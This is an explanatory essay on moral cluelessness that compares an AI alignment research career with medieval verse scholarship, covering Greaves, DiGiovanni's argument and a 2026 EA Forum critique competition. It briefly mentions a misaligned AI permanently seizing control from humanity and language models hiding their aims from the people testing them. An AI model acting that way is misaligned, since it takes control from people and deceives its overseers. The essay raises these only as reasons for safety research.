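# Comparing AI Alignment Work with Unrelated Academic Research under Cluelessness

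## The choice between two research careers, and why long-run effects make it hard

In moral philosophy, cluelessness is the state in which it would be arbitrary to call one action's total consequences better than, worse than or equal to another's. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as a problem for consequentialism, the view that consequences alone determine what a person ought to do. It also matters to anyone who gives consequences some weight, including people who choose a career partly for the good it may do.

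Suppose a researcher has two job offers, one in AI alignment and the other in the study of medieval verse forms, which the researcher enjoys but which has no known bearing on helping others. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers fear that a misaligned system far more capable than people could permanently take control from humanity. Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent this.

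Many people would say that the alignment post is plainly the better choice. On one reading, they are judging the total consequences of taking one post rather than the other, for as long as the effects last.

### Consequences in fact and in expectation

An impartial altruist judges actions by their consequences for everyone affected, however distant in time or space. A person born in a thousand years counts for as much as a neighbour. The altruist might compare the two careers ex post, by asking which will in fact lead to the better history of the world, or ex ante, by asking which is the better choice given what the researcher knows now.

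Ex ante judgements usually rely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alignment post has a 1 in 100 chance of averting a disaster, worth 1,000 units of value, and otherwise achieves nothing, while the verse post yields 2 units for certain. The alignment post has an expected value of 10, so it is the better choice ex ante, even though it turns out worse ex post 99 times out of 100. A researcher who took it and achieved nothing would still have chosen well on the information available.

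A sum like this needs a list of outcomes, with a value and a probability for each, and nobody has such a list for consequences that last for centuries.

### Simple cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that long-run effects that are merely unforeseeable cause little trouble for judging actions in advance. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Long-run effects cause real trouble when there are conflicting reasons to expect them to go one way or the other, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness.

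In the example of simple cluelessness, a person stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The delay shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, lives a different life and has different descendants. The resulting differences in value almost certainly exceed the value of one safe crossing, and no one can say whether they make things better or worse overall.

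G. E. Moore in 1903 and J. J. C. Smart in 1973 hoped to set long-run effects aside by suggesting that an action's effects fade with time, which Smart compared to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that this is implausible because actions change who exists, and the number of changed identities grows from one generation to the next. The good and bad effects can't be expected to cancel out either. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit with equal probability, independently of the others, the total follows a random walk, and its average size grows with the square root of the number of effects. It is about 80 units after 10,000 effects and about 800 after a million. So nobody can have a credence (a degree of belief) much above 50% that one action will turn out better than another.

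Ex ante, however, unforeseeable effects can cancel out. Helping the old lady might lead, through some chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might do so too, through an exactly matching chain. If we give both chains in each such pair equal probability, they don't affect the difference in expected value, and we can choose based on the foreseeable benefit. The choice between the two research posts has countless effects of this kind, because the researcher will catch different trains and delay different strangers in each post. These accidents may shape the future more than anything the researcher publishes, but they give no reason to prefer either post.

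The step from "no more reason to believe one story than the other" to "equal probability" relies on a principle of indifference, which the philosopher James Lenman rejected in 2000. The unrestricted principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could divide the possibilities into red and not red and give red a probability of one half, or divide them into twelve colours and give it one twelfth. Greaves accepts this, but thinks some restricted version must be right, since medical statistics and everyday reasoning about coins depend on one. No one has yet worked out the exact restriction. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves allows.

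### Complex cluelessness

A choice between two actions involves complex cluelessness when there is some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one would tend to be substantially better than those of the other, some reason to think the reverse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves illustrates this with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators ranked it highly because it prevents deaths among children under five. But each child saved also adds a person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may later have children, and lower child mortality changes how many children other parents have. Together, these effects may well be larger than the benefit to the child. Whether they are good or bad depends partly on whether the world has too many people or too few, and there are serious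 arguments on both sides. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that health services paid for by outsiders may weaken the pressure on governments to provide good ones themselves.

We can't use symmetry to cancel out the possible long-run effects of distributing bednets. The arguments that the world is overpopulated draw on different facts from the arguments that it is underpopulated, so the two sets of arguments aren't symmetrical. And no plausible principle implies that a claim has a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

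The alignment post seems to fit the same pattern. Research meant to make AI safer might lower the risk of disaster, but it might also help companies build and sell powerful systems sooner. Both are systematic tendencies, unlike the chance effects of a delayed train. The verse post has few such tendencies, but nobody can say which post has better effects without knowing whether those of the alignment post are good or bad on balance.

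Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. People deciding which job to accept or whether to have children also face conflicting reasons with no agreed weights, yet most of them decide without feeling paralyzed. So, on this view, either some people's unease about charity is excessive or the three conditions do not capture its cause.

### Unawareness

The bednet case involves considerations that somebody has already thought of. Since 2025, part of the debate has turned to possible consequences that nobody has thought of, or that people understand only in outline. Anthony DiGiovanni's essay *Cluelessness* (2026), which shares its short title with the 2016 paper, calls this condition unawareness. For example, "humans keep control of AI and settle other star systems" describes an outcome only in outline, because it covers both wonderful and dreadful futures.

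Under ordinary uncertainty, such as before a die roll, a person doesn't know which number will come up but can list all six and say what each would be worth. The die could also land in countless positions on the table, but the person can ignore these because they don't affect what the roll is worth. An impartial altruist cannot ignore detail in this way, because the value of a future depends on how every being in it fares.

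A new consideration can also reverse a judgement. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might reasonably have wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, to cure diseases and guard against other disasters. Learning that such a system might have the wrong goals could persuade them that it should be delayed. The researcher with two offers cannot know how many such considerations remain undiscovered, or which post they favour.

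Greaves and William MacAskill, in later work that DiGiovanni cites, argue that unawareness challenges precise expected values no more than ordinary uncertainty does, because information is missing in both cases and people can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are trading off. This answer has some force for someone who cares about every detail of the future, but it does not yet show that rough trade-offs between roughly described outcomes are worthless.

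### Belief as a set of probability functions

When a coin is known to be fair, the evidence supports a probability of one half for heads. The evidence is less definite about whether one more alignment researcher will, on balance, make the future better. It may rule out some extreme probabilities without favouring 0.55 over 0.6. Some philosophers conclude that a person who settles on 0.57 has added precision that the evidence does not support. They represent the person's belief by a set of probability functions, one for each reasonable way of weighing the evidence. Greaves explores this approach, known as imprecise credence, as a possible account of cluelessness.

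Each function in the set gives its own expected value, so the person has a range of expected values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that taking the alignment post instead of the verse post makes the world 10 units better if the work helps and 10 units worse if it backfires, and that the evidence allows any probability of helping from 0.4 to 0.7. The difference in expected value then runs from −2 to +4, so the alignment post is better on some of the allowed functions and worse on others.

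This differs from a tie, which a small advantage for one post, say 0.1 units, would settle. Here, that advantage only moves the range to between −1.9 and +4.1, which still includes negative and positive values. According to DiGiovanni, the evidence and the principles of good reasoning do not fix any single figure, so the range does not express doubt about a correct one that more thought would uncover.

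Orthodox Bayesians think that a rational person always has precise probabilities, so they see no special puzzle here. Each person settles on some numbers, and the expected values follow. Greaves says that this may be the right response. Critics can also object that 0.4 and 0.7 are themselves arbitrary. Defenders of imprecision can grant that the edges of the range are vague, but argue that a rough range still misdescribes the evidence less than a single number does. DiGiovanni says that the case for cluelessness does not depend on this or any other particular formal model.

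### DiGiovanni's argument

The June 2026 version of the argument has a normative, a conceptual and an empirical premise. It uses the term "c-prefer", adapted from the 2016 paper. A person c-prefers A to B if they prefer A because of an impartial altruistic comparison of the actions' possible consequences. A researcher who took the alignment post out of loyalty to a friend, or for love of the mathematics, would prefer it without c-preferring it.

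The normative premise sets the standard that a c-preference has to meet. The researcher must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences of both posts, would give the alignment post the higher expected value. DiGiovanni holds that looking good by some rule of thumb is not enough. Jesse Clifton, who has worked with DiGiovanni on related questions, describes this idealised self as having the same evidence as the researcher but being a vastly better reasoner. The researcher does not have to know the answer or produce a number, but DiGiovanni admits that it is unclear what "expect" means if it does not mean calculating a probability-weighted average.

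According to the conceptual premise, a person's understanding of two actions can be so coarse that there is no argument for expecting their idealised self to rank either above the other or to rank them equally. The actions are then incomparable. Under this premise, people should not assign precise expected values to such actions, and they should not always force themselves to make a best guess, even a rough one without numbers.

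The empirical premise is that people's understanding of any two actions' total consequences is this coarse. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to believe it. People can infer little about the possibilities they haven't thought of, and the hypotheses that do occur to them are a biased sample, perhaps tilted towards the interesting ones. When they sort futures into manageable categories, the categories are too broad to show whether an action's expected benefits exceed its harms. And people who try to do good impartially have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions, so they should expect to discover more. DiGiovanni acknowledges that "empirical" is a little loose, because people can agree on these facts and disagree about how much imprecision they justify.

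DiGiovanni argues that people can still trust their comparisons when they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases, so the same reasoning doesn't make every choice arbitrary. Someone who takes a pill only to relieve a headache meets both conditions, but nobody meets either when trying to improve the whole future, which may include superintelligent machines and the settlement of space. On this view, people also can't assume that the consequences they are unaware of cancel out, as they could with the old lady's dictator, because discovering a new consequence should change what they believe about those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry.

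If the premises hold, nobody is justified in c-preferring any action to any other. For the researcher, this means that impartial altruism favours neither the alignment post nor the verse post, but does not rate them as equally good either. Other reasons for choosing remain, and DiGiovanni mentions rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion. The alignment post could therefore still be preferable when all kinds of reasons are considered.

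### The 2025 sequence and the 2026 competition

DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, developed the argument in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, a sequence of four core posts and two background posts. It appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), published on 2 June 2025, sets out a version of expected value that explicitly allows for unawareness. The summary with the three premises followed on 19 June 2026.

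At about the same time, the Forum announced a competition for critiques, with prizes funded by Macroscopic Ventures. *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* (2026) observed that the sequence had drawn little public response and no definitive critique. Entrants could attack a premise or the step from the premises to the conclusion, or they could accept the conclusion and say what an impartial altruist should do next. An entry that changed how people think about the problem could win up to $50,000. In July, Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026) used *AMA* to invite questions from people who wanted to understand the sequence before writing.

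Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* on 29 August that the organisers had received 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize, and Magnus Vinding and an author writing as Impartial Partially shared second. The judges saw promise in the winning essays but said their minds had not changed significantly. They did not award the large prize, which remains open.

That outcome is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni and Clifton were two of the three judges. The third, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, had worked on cluelessness but had no part in the sequence. When a reader questioned the arrangement, an organiser agreed that it was not ideal and said that attempts to recruit other experts had not succeeded.

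Richard Chappell's reply, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), arrived too late to include. Chappell agrees that it can be extremely hard to tell what would be best, but objects that cluelessness in the philosophical sense is the much stronger claim that nobody can realistically reach a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigate. DiGiovanni's stated position is somewhat milder than that. Answering a reader's question in August, DiGiovanni wrote that people are probably clueless at present about every pair of actions, but might be able to compare some of them with far more evidence and better concepts. DiGiovanni added that getting that evidence seems very hard.

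## Separate the claims that "better" can express

Someone who calls the alignment post better than the verse post could have any of four claims in mind:

- A future without misaligned AI is better than a future with it.
- The alignment post is preferable all things considered. This means that it comes out ahead once every kind of reason counts, including duties, character, personal projects and help to people near at hand.
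- The alignment post is c-preferable ex ante. This means that, on what the researcher knows now, an impartial comparison of the possible total consequences favours it.
- The alignment post is among the best uses of a career.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. A vivid account of what a misaligned system might do supports the claim about futures, but it doesn't show that one more researcher would make such a system less likely. A researcher who has promised to join an alignment team has a reason to join, but the promise isn't evidence about how joining would affect the far future.

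### What would support or defeat each claim

The claim about futures compares two outcomes without considering what anyone does to bring them about. People usually support it by pointing out that a misaligned system in permanent control could kill everyone, or leave people alive with no way to change course. In a comment on the EA Forum, Charbel Raphael, a co-founder of the AI safety training programme ML4Good, argues that extinction would end humanity's chance to correct its mistakes, and separates the question of whether people can reduce the risk from whether reducing it is good.

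To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that futures in which AI does what people want are no better than futures in which it doesn't. Humanity's moral record gives some reason to doubt the claim. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think that, because of this record, an AI system built to want what people want might be as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. For instance, a society that approved of slavery might have built machines to preserve it. This narrows the gap in value between the two kinds of future, but it doesn't show that a misaligned system would do better, since its goals might include nothing of value.

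Many kinds of reason can support the claim that the alignment post is preferable all things considered. Greaves holds that consequences should guide decisions "at least in part", which leaves room for other considerations. The researcher may have promised to join the alignment team. They may want to protect friends and relatives from a disaster that could come within ten years, or they may think that a person with the right skills shouldn't stand aside. Such reasons can also defeat the claim. Studying verse may be the researcher's life's work, and the alignment post may be a long flight away from a sick parent.

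Some of these reasons may be weaker than they look. One reader of DiGiovanni's summary objected that the arguments for cluelessness undermine other ways of making decisions, not just consequentialism. The objection seems right about some duties but not others. If the researcher has a duty to avoid causing any harm, however remote, they can't tell which post fulfils it, because either could lead to harm centuries from now. But if they have promised to take one of the posts, they will know on the first day whether they have kept the promise.

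Supporting the claim that the alignment post is c-preferable requires a reason to expect that the researcher's idealised self would rate its total consequences higher. That reason need not come from seeing the far future. In *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?*, an exchange on the EA Forum, a questioner imagined a good general theory of movements that try to shape powerful technologies, and asked whether people who had it would still be clueless about building up the AI safety movement. DiGiovanni grants that much better evidence could in principle end cluelessness, and did not insist that anyone test the theory's conclusion directly. But DiGiovanni suspected that the theory would still fall short, though this was hard to judge without knowing what it contained. Sufficiently advanced AI might do better, but it might also fail, for example if the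 answer depends on facts about worlds with no causal connection to ours.

A critic can defeat this claim by showing that the available reasons don't settle the comparison. The critic doesn't need to show that alignment work does harm, or that the study of verse does more good. But because the claim is ex ante, an alignment project that goes badly in 2040 doesn't defeat it.

The claim about the best uses of a career compares the alignment post with everything else the researcher could do, such as preventing pandemics, improving the treatment of farm animals, or taking a well-paid job and donating most of the income. A researcher with a talent for immunology might have good reason to choose the alignment post over the verse post, but better reason to do something else.

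Violet Hour, who writes on the EA Forum about how effective altruists form beliefs, noticed a similar gap in another debate. A post there had argued that an action can be good without addressing a problem's root causes. Violet Hour agreed, but pointed out that this doesn't show that effective altruists are right to neglect root causes as much as they do. Showing that would require comparing what they do with the alternatives, because doing one thing means giving up the chance to do another.

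"Best" is as ambiguous as "better", because a career may be among the best for its total consequences or among the best once every kind of reason counts. Rankings by total consequences face the same difficulty as the choice between two posts. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that many of the rankings effective altruists have proposed are in tension with reasonable assumptions about how to choose under deep uncertainty. If Mogensen is right, "among the best" may also be uninformative. If no career is c-preferable to any other, alignment research could be called among the best by that standard, but so could verse scholarship and every other job.

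### Which claims follow from which

Many arguments for alignment work move directly from the claim that a misaligned future would be bad to a conclusion about the work's total consequences. To illustrate what this leaves out, suppose that a future without misaligned AI is worth 1,000 units more than a future with it, and that taking the alignment post lowers the chance of misaligned AI by 0.1 percentage points, an expected gain of 1 unit. The post also has other effects, such as helping companies release powerful systems sooner or drawing talented people away from other problems. If the evidence allows any expected value from −5 to +5 for those effects, the total runs from −4 to +6. In this example, the misaligned future is worse and the work makes it less likely, but the total consequences still don't clearly favour the post.

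Raising the stakes doesn't necessarily help. If the better future is worth 10,000 units more, the gain from the post rises to 10 units, but the other effects may grow too, because some of them also affect the long-run future.

The reverse inference also fails. The alignment post could be c-preferable because its methods happen to make medical software more reliable, even if the futures with and without misaligned AI were equally good.

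The alignment post can also be preferable all things considered without being c-preferable. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against forcing uncertain beliefs into precise numbers, gives an everyday case. People don't wander blindly into a busy road, usually because they don't want to be hit by a car. They don't need a view on how their survival will affect the next million years. The essay adds that people can reject an action on other grounds even when an impartial comparison of consequences doesn't rule it out. Likewise, a researcher who takes the alignment post to keep a promise may have a good reason for doing so while having no idea which post has the better total consequences.

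The reverse inference, from better expected consequences to what the researcher should do, holds only if consequences outweigh everything else. For a strict consequentialist who counts everyone equally, they always do, so each claim implies the other. Most people also give weight to other things, so they could accept that the alignment post has the better expected consequences and still think the researcher should stay near a dying parent.

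People can disagree about how much weight a consequence-based reason deserves. One discussion on the Forum considered an action that saves one life and also has a vast long-run effect, equally likely to be good or bad. The long-run effect cancels out in expectation, so the action is worth one life. The discussion compared this with bracketing, in which a person who can't weigh the long-run effects at all sets them aside and chooses based on the life saved. DiGiovanni accepted that, on one version of bracketing, the only remaining impartial reason also favours saving the life, but doubted that it should carry as much weight in the final decision as an expected value of one life would. DiGiovanni found this doubt hard to explain. Someone with an impartial reason for the alignment post therefore still has to say how much weight that reason carries.

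C-preferability is harder to defend than preferability all things considered, because only one kind of reason can support it, and that kind requires comparisons across centuries. But it isn't a stronger version of the same claim, because neither claim implies the other. Similarly, it is harder to show that a novel will still have readers in 500 years than that it is worth reading tonight, but either could be true without the other.

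Having to choose between two actions doesn't show that there is an impartial reason to choose one over the other. DiGiovanni makes this point in reply to Soares and Bergman, quoting their objection that no two actions are ever truly incomparable, because in the end everyone must do something. A researcher whose two offers expire on Friday will take one of them or lose both, but might decide by salary, by climate or by tossing a coin.

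### Two meanings of "all things considered"

The phrase "all things considered" can hide the difference between these claims, because it can mean that every kind of reason counts or that every consequence counts. DiGiovanni uses it both ways in the summary of June 2026. In the main text, DiGiovanni denies that cluelessness makes everything pointless "all things considered", where the phrase includes honesty and compassion. In an appendix, DiGiovanni says that people need an "all-things-considered model of the consequences", which includes near and distant effects but not promises or virtues.

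Speakers often say "all things considered" without specifying whether they mean all the consequences or every kind of reason. Suppose a careers adviser says, "All things considered, alignment research is the better choice." After a talk about space settlement and future generations, the audience will probably hear a claim about total consequences. After a talk about finding work that suits one's values, they will hear a broader claim about every kind of reason. "On balance" and "overall" are ambiguous in the same way. "Once all the consequences count" and "once every kind of reason counts" are clumsier, but they make the claim clear.

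### The motte-and-bailey

People can avoid defending a bold claim by retreating to a modest one when challenged. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described this pattern in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) and named it after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey is land enclosed by a ditch or similar barrier, where people want to live but which they can't hold against a serious attack. The motte is a mound with a tower on it, which is dark and unpleasant but easy to defend. The residents withdraw to the tower when attackers press hard and return to the land when the attackers give up.

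In an argument, the bailey is the bold claim that a speaker wants people to accept, and the motte is the modest claim that the speaker can defend. A speaker might claim, for example, that scientific facts are social inventions. When a physicist objects, the speaker says only that scientists work in institutions that influence what they study. The physicist can't deny this and leaves, and the speaker repeats the original claim. The audience may then believe that the bold claim has survived a challenge, although the speaker never defended it.

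Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, found this pattern in debates about AI risk. The modest claim is that high intelligence could in theory go with almost any set of motivations, so an AI system won't necessarily be friendly to people. A bolder claim is that it has a substantial chance of being unfriendly. The boldest is that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other, so alignment is extremely unlikely. Cooper thinks ambiguous language in two influential papers, by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, encouraged people to confuse these claims, but doubts that either author meant to mislead. If so, the pattern can arise without dishonesty. It can also arise in a group, when some members make the bold claim and others answer critics by defending the modest one.

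Honest ambiguity looks similar at first. A person may call alignment work "better" without having decided what they mean. If they choose one meaning when asked and keep to it, they have only clarified their claim.

Openly conceding a point is also not a motte-and-bailey. Elliott Thornley, who won first prize in the 2026 competition, described a contrived case of a person trapped in a box. DiGiovanni conceded that one action in that case would probably be c-preferable, but could think of no real situation like it. This concession narrows DiGiovanni's original conclusion from every pair of actions to real choices. It would become a motte-and-bailey only if DiGiovanni later repeated the original conclusion as though nobody had found an exception.

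DiGiovanni has also raised this worry about alignment work itself. In a Forum comment about a pair of actions, DiGiovanni said it was "very difficult to deny" that people should prefer the second action all things considered, but worried that this safe claim was being used in place of the claim that they should c-prefer it. The comment then compared working in some "altruistically irrelevant" branch of academic philosophy with trying to prevent AI misalignment. DiGiovanni thought even the supposedly safe claim is "pretty easy to deny" in this case, because preventing misalignment looks clearly preferable only if it is c-preferable.

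If this is right, the tower is weaker than its defenders suppose. People may find it obvious that the researcher should take the alignment post because they assume that its total consequences are better. Without that assumption, a researcher who loves medieval verse has a serious case for continuing to study it. But DiGiovanni states this as a personal opinion and doesn't argue for it in the comment. A defender of alignment work could reply that the chance to protect people alive today is reason enough to take the post. Being clueless about total consequences would not rebut this, because it leaves open how strong that reason is.

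Suppose Ruth tells a group of students at a careers fair that alignment research does more expected good than verse scholarship, counting everyone who will ever live. Tom asks how she has allowed for the chance that the research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, and for effects nobody has thought of. Ruth answers that millions of people alive now may be in danger, and that someone able to help shouldn't spend their life studying verse. Tom agrees that this is a good reason to choose alignment work. An hour later, Ruth tells another group that even the sceptics now accept that alignment research has the higher expected value for the whole future, although Tom agreed only that there was a good reason to choose it.

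Tom had not accepted that. Tom asked about total consequences, and Ruth answered with a reason about living people and the duty to help them. That reason may be good, but it doesn't support what Ruth told either group.

The mistake matters because the two claims justify different things. If alignment work has better total consequences, every impartial altruist has a reason to favour it, whatever their own attachments. This might also justify large sacrifices elsewhere for the sake of future generations. A duty to help when one has the skills gives no such reason to a student who lacks them, and a concern for living people doesn't show that a charity should move money from saving children this year to reducing risks in the next century. Ruth could have avoided the mistake by telling both Tom and the second group, "I can't show that the total consequences are better, but I still think there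 is enough reason to do this work."

### The same move by a sceptic

Sceptics can make the same move in reverse. Suppose that, on another day, Tom tells Ruth that alignment work is pointless and that nothing anyone does matters. Ruth objects that people might die without such work. Tom then says he meant only that neither post is c-preferable to the other, and gives DiGiovanni's reasons about unknown consequences, which Ruth can't readily answer. That evening Tom tells a friend that Ruth couldn't explain why alignment work is worth doing.

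DiGiovanni rejects the idea that cluelessness implies "nothing we do matters". If the argument for cluelessness succeeds, it shows only that impartial altruism, or any other value system with a very wide scope, can't guide action.

It also doesn't follow that alignment work is pointless. If "pointless" means that the work has no important effects, cluelessness doesn't show this, because the effects could be enormous even if nobody can judge their overall direction. If it means that there is no reason to do the work, Tom would have to show that all the other reasons fail too. If he means that researchers should leave alignment for other work, the argument from unawareness doesn't support him, because if no action is c-preferable to any other, leaving is not c-preferable to staying.

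Cluelessness can still reasonably change what someone does. In a Forum discussion about whether DiGiovanni's sequence had changed people's priorities, one reader said they would have been "significantly likelier to work on AI safety" if they hadn't read it. They were working on animal welfare, a cause they already cared about. They had lost confidence in one kind of reason but still thought some things mattered. Someone who had considered alignment work only for its effects on the whole future might make a similar change, while someone with a promise to keep might not.

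### A check for the reader

A reader can test either side's argument by writing down the exact claim, identifying the kind of reason given for it, and asking whether that reason would still support the claim if the long-run effects were unknown.

The reason can be hard to name because people often offer their conclusion instead. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that a strong feeling that one should choose an option is not itself a reason to choose it. A reason is something about the option that makes it worth choosing. The essay applies this to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Someone who calls the malaria charity better might think that its total consequences are better, or that some of its consequences are better and ignorance about the rest shouldn't override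 this. If neither is their reason, DiGiovanni says, they should admit that their standard is not impartial or not about consequences, and be willing to defend it in its own right.

The table applies the check to reasons for choosing the alignment post.

| Reason offered | Does it survive if long-run effects are unknown? | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| "It makes the whole future better in expectation." | No | The post is c-preferable, if the speaker can answer the argument for cluelessness |
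| "It could protect people alive today." | Yes, if there is good evidence about the near-term effects | The post is preferable all things considered. It is c-preferable only if an impartial comparison may set the unknown effects aside |
| "I promised the team I would join." | Yes | The post is preferable all things considered |
| "I want to be someone who helps when there is danger." | Yes, if trying to help is what counts, whatever the distant results | The post is preferable all things considered |
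| "It is obviously better." | There is nothing to test until the speaker gives a reason | Nothing yet |

A reason that passes the check may still be weak, for example if the researcher made the promise casually to a team that has since hired someone else. If a reason fails the check, it may still be good, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why the unknown effects don't defeat it. The check also applies to a sceptic's claims: unknown long-run effects are a relevant reason for saying that neither post is c-preferable, but they don't show that a promise to join the alignment team has no force.

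DiGiovanni gives a practical reason for this sort of honesty. One person might work on AI risk because they have weighed all the possible consequences and don't find it arbitrary to call the work good in expectation. Another might have no idea whether their idealised self would favour the work, but do it because nobody has suggested anything better. Both may do the same work, but DiGiovanni expects the second person to be more open to a better idea, provided they have admitted to themselves that this is their reason.

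## Specify the two options without building in success

On 28 August 2026, Ben West and DiGiovanni worded the comparison differently in a Forum discussion that Tremlett (2026) hosted in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. West asked whether someone who thinks giving to charity is better than torture should also believe that "AI alignment is better than misalignment". A few hours later, in a comment about the motte-and-bailey, DiGiovanni instead wrote "try to prevent AI misalignment". West compared two ways the world could turn out, while DiGiovanni compared two things a person could do.

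The wording of the options can settle the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. If the researcher's option is "preventing misalignment", the research has worked by definition, and the only question left is whether a future without misaligned AI is better. In practice, research intended to prevent misalignment may fail or make the problem worse. "Making AI safe" also assumes success, though this is harder to notice in a job title. Opponents can likewise build in failure by calling the job "speeding up dangerous AI".

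A description of an option leaves success open if the researcher could do everything in it and still fail. "Preventing misalignment" builds in success, whereas a researcher can spend five years writing tests for language models even if no company ever uses the tests.

"Trying to prevent misalignment" passes the test but is too vague, because it names a motive rather than an activity. Two colleagues who run the same experiments, one to protect humanity and the other for the salary, will affect AI in much the same way. People who share the motive might also do very different things, from proving theorems to lobbying ministers.

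### What the description must fix

The project matters because work called alignment varies so much. A commenter on *Defining alignment research*, an Alignment Forum post, noted that people who dislike making AI more capable might leave scalable oversight for agent foundations. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents. The commenter thought scalable oversight was more likely to help AI companies build more capable systems.

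The employer and the publication policy matter because they influence who uses the results. The essay *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that no technical field is sure to help, though researchers would like to find one so that they need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. The effects of alignment work also depend on who receives the ideas and how they apply them. The same test for hidden aims might go to one company's safety team, to every company, or to nobody.

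It also matters who would otherwise fill the post. As Greaves points out, when we compare two actions, the effects that count are the differences between their consequences. If a second candidate would complete nine tenths of the same research, the researcher's choice is responsible for only the last tenth. The same is true of harm. If the research would also help companies build stronger systems, nine tenths of that help would arrive anyway. A good runner-up therefore makes the choice less important, but doesn't show whether the work is good or bad on balance.

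The comparison also has to include what the runner-up does. If the researcher takes the alignment post, the second candidate may write software for a bank, and somebody else gets the verse post. If the researcher turns down the alignment post and there is no second candidate, the alignment group may return the money to its donor, and the comparison must then include what the donor does with it.

In the running example, the alignment post might be a five-year job at a small non-profit that sells no AI products. The researcher will work on methods for detecting when a language model hides its aims from the people testing it. The non-profit shows its methods to the large AI companies first and publishes them three months later. The runner-up is slightly less able and would join the bank if not hired. The verse post is a five-year university fellowship with some teaching, and its runner-up would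 become a schoolteacher if not hired.

This description does not guarantee that the methods will work, that companies will use them, or that companies will use them only for safety. Those are possible results, so they belong in the estimate of consequences, each with whatever probability or range of probabilities the evidence allows. The researcher may also be unsure about some facts in the description, such as whether the runner-up would accept, and can treat them the same way.

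Someone who wants to refute DiGiovanni can choose the most favourable details because, as West observed in the same discussion, a single pair of actions with one c-preferable to the other would disprove the claim that no such pair exists. But showing that one carefully chosen project is c-preferable would not show that alignment posts in general are c-preferable to verse posts.

### The other post has effects too

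Altruistically irrelevant research is done for reasons other than helping others and has no known route to large benefit or harm. It could still have large effects that nobody has foreseen, so its value should not be assumed to be zero. The verse fellow will teach students, some of whom will go into government or software. A statistical method for telling one poet's work from another's could also help a police force identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet.

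Motive alone doesn't make research irrelevant in this sense. Another comment on *Defining alignment research* classed studying neural networks out of pure curiosity as basic science, neither alignment work nor work to make AI more capable. But the results of such research could reach AI companies within weeks. Research on medieval verse is a better baseline because its results would affect AI much less directly.

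Research can produce results far from its purpose. According to Macmillan's *Zooming In*, a feature in a history textbook, gunpowder was an accidental by-product of Daoist alchemists' search for an elixir of immortality. Hayden's *Gunpowder in Medieval China* describes a text from the mid-800s in which experimenters heated sulphur, saltpetre and realgar, an arsenic mineral, with honey. The mixture burned their hands and faces and destroyed the house.

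A reader raised this case with DiGiovanni in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's question session. The reader called the search for eternal life "ostensibly" altruistic and doubted that even a perfectly rational alchemist could have given a justified probability to the horrors of modern warfare. But the reader also guessed that somebody would have discovered gunpowder eventually. If so, the alchemists made it available some years earlier, and only the harm of having it sooner counts against them. Even now, the net effect of those extra years is hard to judge, since people have also used explosives to dig mines and canals.

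The example is limited evidence about the verse post. The alchemists were heating reactive chemicals, and they knew the mixture was dangerous once the house had burned down. A study of rhyme schemes comes with no comparable warning and seems much less likely to produce a weapon. The example still shows that we can't conclude research is harmless just because its purpose is.

West doubted that historical examples of this kind are as persuasive as they appear, because studies of the lasting effects of past events generally find weaker effects than people imagine. This is some reason to expect the systematic influence of most research to fade. It doesn't show that all influence fades, because such studies measure things like incomes and attitudes, while Greaves's argument about changed identities concerns which people exist.

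The verse post also keeps a capable person out of AI. Counting the AI research they would have done as a drawback of the verse post and again as a benefit of the alignment post includes the same difference twice. And if alignment work does more harm than good, keeping the researcher out of it is an advantage.

### Which effects cancel

Some consequences will happen whichever post the researcher takes. If these are worth *S*, and the other consequences of the alignment post and the verse post are worth *a* and *v* respectively, the totals are *S* + *a* and *S* + *v*. The difference is *a* − *v*, however large or uncertain *S* is. Greaves therefore rejects Fred Feldman's assumption that comparing two acts requires estimating each act's full expected value.

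Strictly speaking, few distant events are shared in this way, because even a delayed train changes who is born. Such effects can still cancel ex ante if the possibilities mirror each other. Suppose one possible history is better than another by an amount *d*. The alignment post leads to the better history and the verse post to the worse with probability *p*, and the reverse happens with probability *q*. These two possibilities together add (*p* − *q*) × *d* to the expected advantage of the alignment post, so they add nothing if *p* equals *q*.

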